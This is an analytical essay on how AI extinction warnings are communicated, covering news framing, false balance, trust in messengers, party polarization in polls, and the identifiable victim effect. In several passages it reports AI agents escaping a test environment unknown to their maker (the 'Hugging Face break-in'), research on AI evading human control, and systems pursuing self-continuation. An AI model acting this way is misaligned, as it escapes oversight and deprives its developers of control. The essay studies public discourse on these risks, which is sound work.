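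There is better evidence about whom reporters quote. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The remaining third included everyone else, including people from government and universities. This affects what readers learn, since Vicsek and colleagues found that coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

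People at AI companies also issue many of the warnings about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares these companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who kept asking for more research into a harm that scientists had already found. He argues that AI companies fill the discussion with harms that may come later. Such a strategy could explain why an executive would talk about extinction while selling the product, but it does not explain well why an employee would resign over the risk. A speaker's motive also does not show whether the warning is true. Reporters can help readers judge a warning by quoting more people who have no commercial interest in AI, whichever side they take.

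### When balance misleads

Reporters often handle a dispute by quoting someone from each side. When the evidence strongly favours one side, this misleads readers, and critics call it false balance. The best-known example is coverage of climate change. In 2004 Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles that had appeared in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation could account for it. Climate scientists had largely agreed by the mid-1990s that people were contributing, but someone who relied on these newspapers could reasonably have thought they were evenly split.

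The Boykoffs could measure climate coverage against a scientific finding, but AI researchers have reached no agreed finding on whether people will lose control of AI. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might make a similar complaint about articles that follow every warning with a sceptic, but on this question those articles are reporting a real disagreement. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the assumptions behind academic claims about existential risk from AI. Human-IST's summary of the review, also titled *AI going rogue?* (2026), describes the 81 papers as a fragmented literature with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Yet the worry is not a fringe one, since the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023.

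Reporters can still create false balance on narrower points. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had got out of their test, and some senior people in the field say they fear extinction. A reporter who sets these established facts against a quotation calling the whole subject marketing makes them look doubtful. Critics of extinction talk can make the opposite complaint, that an article gives a speculative account of an AI takeover the same standing as a documented case of discrimination.

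When a story quotes one person from each side, readers also cannot tell whether the sceptic represents half the field or a tenth of it, or whether the two experts disagree about everything or only about how likely the risks are. In a field without a consensus, a reporter can inform readers better by explaining what both experts accept and where they disagree. For example, two researchers might agree that current agents sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend, but disagree about whether safeguards will keep up as agents become more capable.

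### Whether frames change minds

Framing AI in a single sentence seems to have little effect on support for it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in March 2020 with 1,936 American adults. One group read a "social progress" frame, in which AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" frame, in which AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both and a fourth read neither. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

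Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the progress frame and 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box frame. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, so the two groups' answers overlapped almost entirely. People who read no frame averaged 2.50, and neither group differed reliably from them. Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, friendly robots, or murderous machines from films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was highest (2.70) when people saw the voice assistants with the progress frame and lowest (2.22) when they saw the murderous machines with the Pandora's box frame.

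Even the group that saw no frame began by reading a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". A definition can frame a subject as much as a headline can, so this group was not free of framing.

Longer texts have had larger effects. In a survey experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. The articles covered similar topics, including health care, education and public safety. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.40 points compared with the definition alone, and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. The risks article also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, while the benefits article increased it by 0.24. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21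 after the risks article and did not clearly change after the benefits article.

Readers of the risks article became somewhat less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones (0.22 points) and more inclined to say that scientists should understand AI's dangers before releasing more of it (0.31 points). By lowering confidence in science, such an article could weaken a campaign that relies on scientists as messengers.

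These figures may overstate the effect of each article. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to skim, so it probably kept more careless respondents. Comparing the two groups of readers avoids most of this problem. Their expectations of AI differed by 1.2 points, which is a large difference for a few minutes' reading. But the risks article dealt mainly with errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write, so the result is mostly about harms close to daily life.

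A common complaint about the news is that phrases such as "the model thinks" or "the system decided" mislead people about what AI is. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, found that journalists do use such language, though it does not dominate their coverage. A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested the complaint. Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots' underlying models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content, one that described AI in human terms and one that did not. For example, "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version became "the mechanisms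 behind them" in the other.

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 815 people who had passed a reading test. They compared people's views before and after reading, using 13 measures that included who is to blame when AI does harm and whether people might lose control of it. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The study tested only a single reading, so years of reading about machines that "want" things could still have an effect.

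Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read a packet of published articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single session could change people's views. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit a change than no change, were about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for AI's effect on society. They measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change.

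The result on loss of control, the subject closest to the extinction warning, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also had no comparison group for the packet in this analysis and compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. They asked different questions about safety testing before and after people read the packet, which could explain part of the change in answers. The finding about AI's effect on society is more reliable, though some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

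The experiments suggest that what a text tells people matters more than how it is worded. Campaigners will probably change few minds by replacing every "thinks" with "computes" or by adding a robot to a poster. Several pages of warnings can change some views by the end of a survey, but none of these experiments tested whether the change lasted.

### A definition that calms people

An explanation of AI can help one communicator and work against another's aims. The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that tests messages for campaigners. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends first defining AI plainly as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. It then advises adding that AI is not aware or conscious as people are, and that people choose the data, design and test the programs, and put the results to use.

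FrameWorks wants the public to understand bias in AI. Its researchers found that many people picture AI as humanity's opponent, a force that acts by itself and may replace them. Others think of it as an objective tool that goes wrong only when a bad person uses it. Neither picture helps people see why a program that police use to predict crime might send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods. FrameWorks recommends explaining that past over-policing led to more arrests there, that those arrests went into the data and that AI "echoes" them. Communicators can then argue for regulation as a matter of justice.

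The research behind this advice involved 8,255 people, most of them in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The FrameWorks Institute compared people who read a short message with people who read nothing, and reported effects mostly between 2% and 7%. For example, a message about the people involved at every stage led to about 4% less agreement that AI does not need humans. A message comparing AI to an echo of the interests of the powerful led to a 6.5% improvement in understanding that biased AI does harm.

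FrameWorks also reports that its definitions calmed fears of a takeover, and it counts this as a success. The evidence for this is thinner, because its survey questions covered whether AI could become conscious or manage without people, but not whether it might take over. The finding comes from interviews and six online focus groups in August 2023, with 36 participants in all. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". They seemed reassured after reading that AI is not conscious, and the conversation moved on to harms people could do something about.

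This is compatible with what Hou and colleagues found, because they changed only the wording of articles, whereas FrameWorks told people outright that AI has no awareness.

Someone who wants the public to take the extinction warning seriously would count the same result as a failure, because her audience would be less worried about extinction. Whether the definition informs or misinforms people depends on whether the fear it removes was mistaken.

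FrameWorks treats that fear as a misconception, and there is a serious case for doing so. People build and run today's AI systems, and much of the popular fear resembles films in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers. Predictions of a takeover also rest on assumptions that are hard to check, such as the models of accelerating growth that Bareis and colleagues found in the papers they reviewed. Fear of a takeover can also do harm. People who see AI as an outside force may blame "the algorithm" for an insurance company's decision, or conclude, like the truck driver in Minnesota, that they have no control over any of it.

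Those who warn of catastrophe reply that their argument does not depend on consciousness. A chess program can beat its owner without being aware of the game, and a capable system with the wrong goal could do great damage without being aware of it. "Finding patterns in data" describes how developers train a system, and it sets no obvious limit on what the system can do afterwards. Human involvement also does not guarantee human control. People were involved at every stage before the Hugging Face break-in, from building the agents to setting up the test, yet OpenAI did not know that its agents had got out. Experts disagree about whether people can keep control of more capable systems, so defining AI as something humans control favours one side of that disagreement.

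The reply is convincing about control, but FrameWorks still has a good point about consciousness. Some people fear AI because they think it is already conscious, and a communicator who leaves that belief uncorrected to keep them worried is not informing them. Correcting it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. The participants who felt reassured seem to have stopped believing both that AI is conscious and that it could escape human control, as if the second required the first.

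The definition is also out of date. FrameWorks ran its surveys when most people knew AI as something that answered questions or sorted applications, and it told readers in one of its texts that humans must interpret AI's results and put them to use. That is not true of an agent that carries out a long task with little supervision.

Some campaigners may want to calm fears of an AI takeover because they expect those fears to distract people from bias and other present harms, but *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found no such effect. A communicator who cares about both could keep the accurate part of the definition and drop the reassurance. She would explain that AI is not conscious, that people build it from data that contains their biases, and that a program with no wishes of its own can still do things nobody intended.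 FrameWorks did not test a text like this, so its research doesn't show whether listeners would take in both dangers or hear "not conscious" and stop worrying.

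## Trust in messengers and party division

People judge a warning partly by who gives it. Researchers usually divide source credibility into expertise, which is whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject, and trustworthiness, which is whether the audience thinks the speaker would tell the truth about it. Because both depend on the audience, a careful scientist has little credibility with listeners who believe someone is paying her to frighten them.

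In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article argued that atomic submarines were already feasible. Some students read that it came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several such articles, more students moved towards the author's view when they thought the source was credible. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because students remembered the arguments better than who had made them. A respected messenger may therefore make a warning more persuasive at first but make little difference later.

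### Who knows, and whom people believe

Few people who warn about AI are both highly expert and highly trusted. AI company leaders know things about their systems that outsiders cannot check, but they also sell those systems. In September 2026, CBS News found that Americans tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own.

The public trusts academics more. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But many academics do not see the newest systems before release, and some receive research money from AI companies.

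Employees who resign have seen the work from inside and have given something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He also said AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Former employees are good witnesses to what managers knew and which safeguards they skipped, but Coxon's forecast is weaker testimony because colleagues who saw the same things disagree with it.

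People who leave an AI company can still have a stake in the debate. Jeffrey Ladish quit Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. A sceptic could point out that his organisation depends on people thinking the danger is real. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quotes Kokotajlo worrying about the opposite problem, that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

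Clergy and parents have little technical expertise, but some people trust them a great deal. Trust in clergy is mostly local. Only 30% of Americans rated the honesty of clergy highly in Gallup's 2024 survey of professions, yet a minister's own congregation may listen to her more closely than to any scientist. Weak evidence suggests that religious audiences would be receptive. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, found in data from October 2025 that spirituality and being a woman were the only personal characteristics that noticeably predicted concern about AI. Both effects were small, and the statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

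Parents can speak with authority about what a chatbot did to their child, as several bereaved parents did before a US Senate committee in September 2025, but not about whether an AI agent could escape its owner. They can still pass on what others have found, and this may influence the people close to them. Real Good Center's *The Messenger Is The Message* (2015) summarised research suggesting that on global warming people pay particular attention to those closest to them, such as family and friends. In a later experiment in North Carolina, schoolchildren who studied climate change made their parents more concerned about it, and conservative parents changed the most.

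### Whether company warnings are marketing

Critics of the AI companies have a plausible account of why an executive would say his product might destroy the world. The claim implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors, and it lets the company present itself as the careful one. If governments respond with expensive rules, a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a newcomer cannot. Several super PACs, which are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, make this charge against Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included leading donors to AI safety.

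A common argument is that a warning deserves more belief when it goes against the speaker's own interest. There is good experimental evidence that audiences do find such statements more persuasive. In the 1960s Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read statements by a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors had too much power, but he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued that they needed more, since he seemed to have nothing to gain.

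It is harder to say whether the AI companies are really arguing against their interest. Trump, who dismisses the warnings, asked why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*). Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, also thinks the warnings hurt business. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminded passengers of crashes, and she argues that Amodei's talk of safety likewise suggests to the public that all AI is unsafe. Amodei answers that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Gioino's analogy and the unfavorable polls she cites can't show that he is wrong.

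She also concedes that the same warnings reassure engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence, and this complicates the reply. A company can therefore lose public goodwill by issuing a warning and still win contracts because of it. Listeners can learn more from what a company gives up. It gives up more by disclosing an embarrassing incident, or by stopping profitable work while rivals continue, than by asking the whole industry to slow down.

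People can also believe a company's warnings about AI while distrusting the solutions it proposes. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said in September that nobody can trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should take them seriously when they call their own technology dangerous, and that strict regulation should follow. If much of the public agrees with her, campaigners will benefit from quoting executives' admissions of danger but will lose support if they cite the same executives' policy proposals.

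Experiments have hardly tested any of this for AI. The framing experiments by Bingaman, Hou and their colleagues did not compare speakers. Researchers could test this directly by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, an employee who had resigned, a professor or a pastor, then asking participants separately whether the danger is real and whether the proposed law is a good idea.

Many Americans trust neither party to handle AI. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 26% said they trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 19% said the Republicans and 49% said neither (ABC News). In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally (Boston 25 News). Only about half of each party's supporters said their party was better equipped than the other.

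### Telling people what experts agree on

Consensus messaging tells people what most experts think about a claim they cannot check themselves. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues developed it for climate change, where the standard message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. Most people guess a much lower figure. In van der Linden's "gateway belief" model, correcting the guess makes people a little more certain that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, which in turn raises their support for action.

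The first step works reliably, but the later ones much less so. A study published in 2024 tested the message on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but it had no direct effect on support for public action. The legal scholar Dan Kahan had earlier objected that campaigners publicised the consensus for years while Americans grew more divided over climate change. He argued that people discount experts whose conclusions they associate with the other side.

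For AI, it is hard even to find an honest number to give the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The groups disagreed about how much AI safety matters, but 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

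That 78% would be weak support for a consensus message, because the sample is small and someone can think researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe while considering it very unlikely. Many of the experts also didn't know the arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with quite different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. In a much larger 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. Campaigners can call this figure alarming for any technology, while their opponents can say that half the field puts the chance at 5% or lower.

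Journalists can just as honestly summarise expert opinion as sceptical. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An expert may agree with that and still think AI researchers should be concerned about the risk, as 78% did in one survey. A communicator who said that "the experts agree" on extinction would lose credibility once her audience came across a distinguished researcher who didn't. She would be safer saying that experts disagree widely about the odds, but that most of those in one survey thought researchers should be concerned.

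### How climate became a party issue

A party cue is a signal from a trusted politician or outlet that shows supporters which position their side takes on an issue. Following one can be reasonable, because few people have time to study a subject like emissions trading, and a voter who has agreed with a senator on many other issues may sensibly trust his judgement on this one. But cues can influence people more than a policy's content does. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal students supported even a harsh welfare programme if they read that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if Republicans did. Most of them said that the details of the policy had persuaded them.

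Climate change did not begin as a party issue in the United States. In 1988 the Republican candidate for president, George H. W. Bush, promised to act on it. In the late 1990s just under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about 4 in 10 Republicans did. In between, a Democratic administration signed the Kyoto treaty to cut emissions, a Republican one rejected it, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, became the best-known campaigner on the subject.

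Republican politicians and industry groups spread doubt about climate science. But the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and found that Republican scepticism tracked messages from Democratic politicians more closely than those from Republican ones. Republicans seem to have reacted against Democratic messengers as well as following their own. If people respond to AI warnings the same way, prominent Democrats could turn Republicans against a warning by repeating it often enough.

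### Where the parties stand on AI

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports six years of answers to the same question. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2025 the parties were about level, at 50% and 51%. By June 2026 the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. Over two years, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 70%.

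This history explains why AI has looked like an unusually non-partisan issue. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in October 2025, when the two parties' levels of concern were crossing. They have since moved apart.

Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among the moderates of either party. Over the same period, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

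The gap between the parties in autumn 2026 varied by question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The table shows this result alongside others.

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Boston 25 News, September | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
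| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| ABC News, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| ABC News, October | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% |
| ABC News, October | Oppose a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% |
| Public First, in The Blaze, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |

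The last row groups people by their 2024 vote and suggests that the most convinced pessimists come equally from Democratic and Republican voters. But more Democratic voters (58%) than Republican voters (44%) wanted a pause in AI development.

CBS News reported that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is largely consistent with the 16-point party gap on extinction, because most people in both parties still don't call the risk high. Someone's party is therefore a poor guide to their answer. Most Republicans agree with most Democrats on regulation and local data centres, though the Republican majorities are smaller.

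### The signals of 2026

President Trump gave his supporters the clearest cue about where to stand on AI risk, one they could understand without knowing anything about AI. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote a series of posts in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam" (Gulf News). In another post, he blamed the "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left" (indy100, *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*). He also wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world or that data centres harm neighbourhoods are "the same people" who had warned about climate change (Hindustan Times).

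Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave reporters a milder reading of the president's words, saying he meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" (Truthout). Many experts who worry about AI would agree that this is the likelier outcome. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, had already blamed the public's dislike of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (The Philadelphia Inquirer), a phrase that portrays the people giving the warnings as an interest group.

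Trump's posts cannot have caused the shift that Pew measured, because that survey took place in June. Republican concern had already fallen from 59% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, before he returned to office. His support for the industry in 2025 and 2026 may have kept concern low. In October, 53% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement supported more data centres nationally, the highest share of any group, against 30% of all Americans (ABC News). These Republicans may be following his lead, or they may already have liked new industry.

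Other messages about AI have backers on both the left and the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities that included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding companies accountable. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. A declaration like this gives people on each side a name they already trust. But The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the signatories do not all share the fear of extinction, and agreeing on a principle is easier than voting for the same bill. None of the four leads a party, and the president and the Speaker probably have more influence on most Republican voters.

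Partisan outlets have not divided as clearly as politicians. In September the right-wing site The Blaze told its readers that "both sides of the political aisle have the same fear". The left-wing site Talking Points Memo reported the same poll in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* and also saw "little difference between Republicans and Democrats". Two articles are weak evidence, and systematic studies are scarce. Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere analysed about 7,500 articles from 2019 to 2021 and found liberal outlets more negative about AI than conservative ones, mainly because of worries about bias. In the later articles that Allaham and colleagues classified, the two sides also differed in subject, and extinction was a more common theme on the right.

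Liberal outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones, but concern among the general public was 14 points lower for Democrats than for Republicans. Readers therefore did not simply absorb the tone of their side's press. An outlet may influence which danger its readers think of first more than how worried they are overall. If so, a conservative and a liberal who both tell a pollster that AI frightens them could want quite different laws.

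### After the midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections gave both parties a reason to take a clearer position on AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*), so many people who voted Republican must hold this view.

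Two political networks spent heavily to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, funded by the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, an American group separate from the London pollster of the same name, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Its funders include Amodei and Anthropic. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. But Leading the Future picked many safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted.

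Neither network followed party lines. Leading the Future supported Republicans and moderate Democrats, and Public First helped both Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then came out for state AI regulation that its funders oppose (NDTV Profit). Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

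Democratic politicians have given voters a stronger cue since the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to prioritise protecting Americans from "AI billionaires". Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator for Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology magnates who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

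The Democrats had other advantages in 2026, including an unpopular president, and nobody can say how many seats the issue of AI won them. But their belief that it helped may be enough to affect the politics of the warning. Voters who hear about the extinction risk mostly in speeches against Republican donors have a reason to see it as a Democratic issue, which is roughly what happened to climate change after Gore took it up. Democratic control may also produce laws that AI safety advocates want, but campaigners who welcome those laws may find Republican audiences harder to reach afterward.

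### Arguing from the other side's values

The sociologist Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg have studied a way to reach such an audience by arguing for a position from values the listener already holds, which they call moral reframing. Liberals tend to stress fairness and protection from harm, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In a 2013 study by Feinberg and Willer, conservatives who read about pollution as contamination, with pictures of filthy water and air, expressed more support for environmental protection than those who read about the harm people do to nature.

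People rarely appeal to the other side's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to conservative values. Later tests of this approach, called moral reframing, have had mixed results, and most of them measured opinions a few minutes after people read a single text.

For AI the evidence is only indirect. A campaigner could tell conservatives that children should learn right and wrong from their parents, not a company's chatbot, or that no machine should make decisions that belong to people. She could tell liberals that a few firms are gambling with everyone's safety for private profit. The October poll suggests that some of these themes would appeal across party lines more than others. Majorities of both Democrats (68%) and Republicans (55%) saw a high risk that people will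 lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. On economic inequality, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk (ABC News). The attack on billionaires that suited Democratic candidates in November is therefore probably a poor choice for a mixed audience.

Those figures show which dangers each party already recognises, but not whether talking about human decisions would make Republicans more worried about losing control of AI or more willing to support a law. To find out, researchers would have to write the same warning in two moral framings, show them to conservatives, and compare their responses with those of conservatives who read neither.

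The speaker also has to be believable. A secular engineer who suddenly talks about the sanctity of human life will sound scripted, whereas a pastor can say the same thing credibly because she says it every week. Moral reframing changes the argument, but with AI its success may depend on finding speakers who hold the values it appeals to.

### What would show that AI is following climate

The first sign that an issue is becoming partisan is a widening gap between the parties on an identical question. A gap alone doesn't show this, since the parties differ on nearly everything. By that measure, AI is already partly polarized. On YouGov's question about extinction, concern among liberals went from 3 points below that of conservatives to 17 points above in about three years. The gap on global warming took about a decade to reach 34 points. Conservative concern about extinction has hardly fallen,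 but this offers little reassurance because most of the early divergence on climate also came from Democrats becoming more convinced. These comparisons are rough because people change how they label themselves, and a worried conservative in 2023 may have called himself a moderate by 2026.

So far Pew has found changes in concern only at the ideological ends. Changes among moderates would be more telling. If moderate Republicans also became less concerned and moderate Democrats more concerned, the cue would have reached people who don't follow politics closely.

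The best-educated Republicans and Democrats are the furthest apart on climate change, because people who follow the news are better at learning what their side thinks. If the same pattern appeared for AI, more information would no longer bring people together, and communicators could not rely on explaining the facts.

The next serious incident would provide the best evidence. If AI agents shut down a hospital network and concern rose by similar amounts in both parties, that would count against the comparison with climate, however large the gap had been beforehand. If concern rose among Democrats while Republicans told pollsters that the press had exaggerated the story, people would have begun to accept or reject facts according to their party. Polls taken after the Hugging Face break-in cannot settle this, because few pollsters had asked the same questions just before it. Pew Research Center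 asked its question a few weeks before the break-in, and repeating it would give the first comparable result since the president called the danger a hoax.

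## Risks that have no identifiable victim yet

Anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe has to describe a disaster that has not yet killed anybody. Campaigners on other subjects can usually point to a victim. In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas. In September 2015, when the Syrian war was already in its fifth year, Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" surged after newspapers printed a photograph of a drowned Syrian boy, according to Arithmetic of Compassion's *One Picture Broke the Heart of the World* (2016). Psychologists have often explained such cases by the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to respond more strongly to one known person in need than to many anonymous ones.

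Other tendencies could produce the same response. Vividness is how easily an audience can picture something, and a description of a burning hospital can be vivid without naming a patient. Availability leads people to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, so many overestimate the danger of flying just after a crash. Psychological distance is how remote a danger seems because it is far off in time or place, or would happen to people unlike oneself. People also grow numb to large numbers. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert et al., 2015) describes how each further life saved can count for less than the one before, so a disaster with 200,000 victims may not feel twice as bad as one with 100,000.

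An AI catastrophe is at a disadvantage in attracting public concern because it is hard to picture, has no past examples, seems far off and could have billions of victims. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, discussed four possible causes of the effect, and their experiments gave most support to the idea that people care more when a larger share of those at risk would be saved. Baby Jessica was the only person in the well, so rescuing her would save everyone in danger. By that reasoning, a threat to all of humanity should instead alarm people more than almost anything else, but polls on what Americans consider the country's most important problem show little sign of this.

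### How much of the effect survives

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on the identifiable victim effect, a small study of 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. The researchers paid each person $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People who saw a photograph and description of a hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

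Half the participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 to the statistical victims, so the lesson reduced giving to the girl without increasing giving to the statistical victims. In another version, adding the statistics to the girl's story also reduced giving, according to The Decision Lab's *The identifiable victim effect in charitable contributions*. People who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics, even though sympathy was the proposed explanation for these results.

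The two appeals differed in more than the number of victims. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that the girl's appeal had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The other appeal used bullet points, had no picture or such explanation, and covered adults as well as children. In two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, Hart and colleagues made the appeals more alike and found no significant differences between those about one person and those about many.

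In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from earlier experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave or offered. That is roughly what you would see if 52.5% of the people shown an identified victim gave more than the typical amount, compared with 47.5% of the others. The average was 0.10 for a single identified victim and slightly negative for an identified group.

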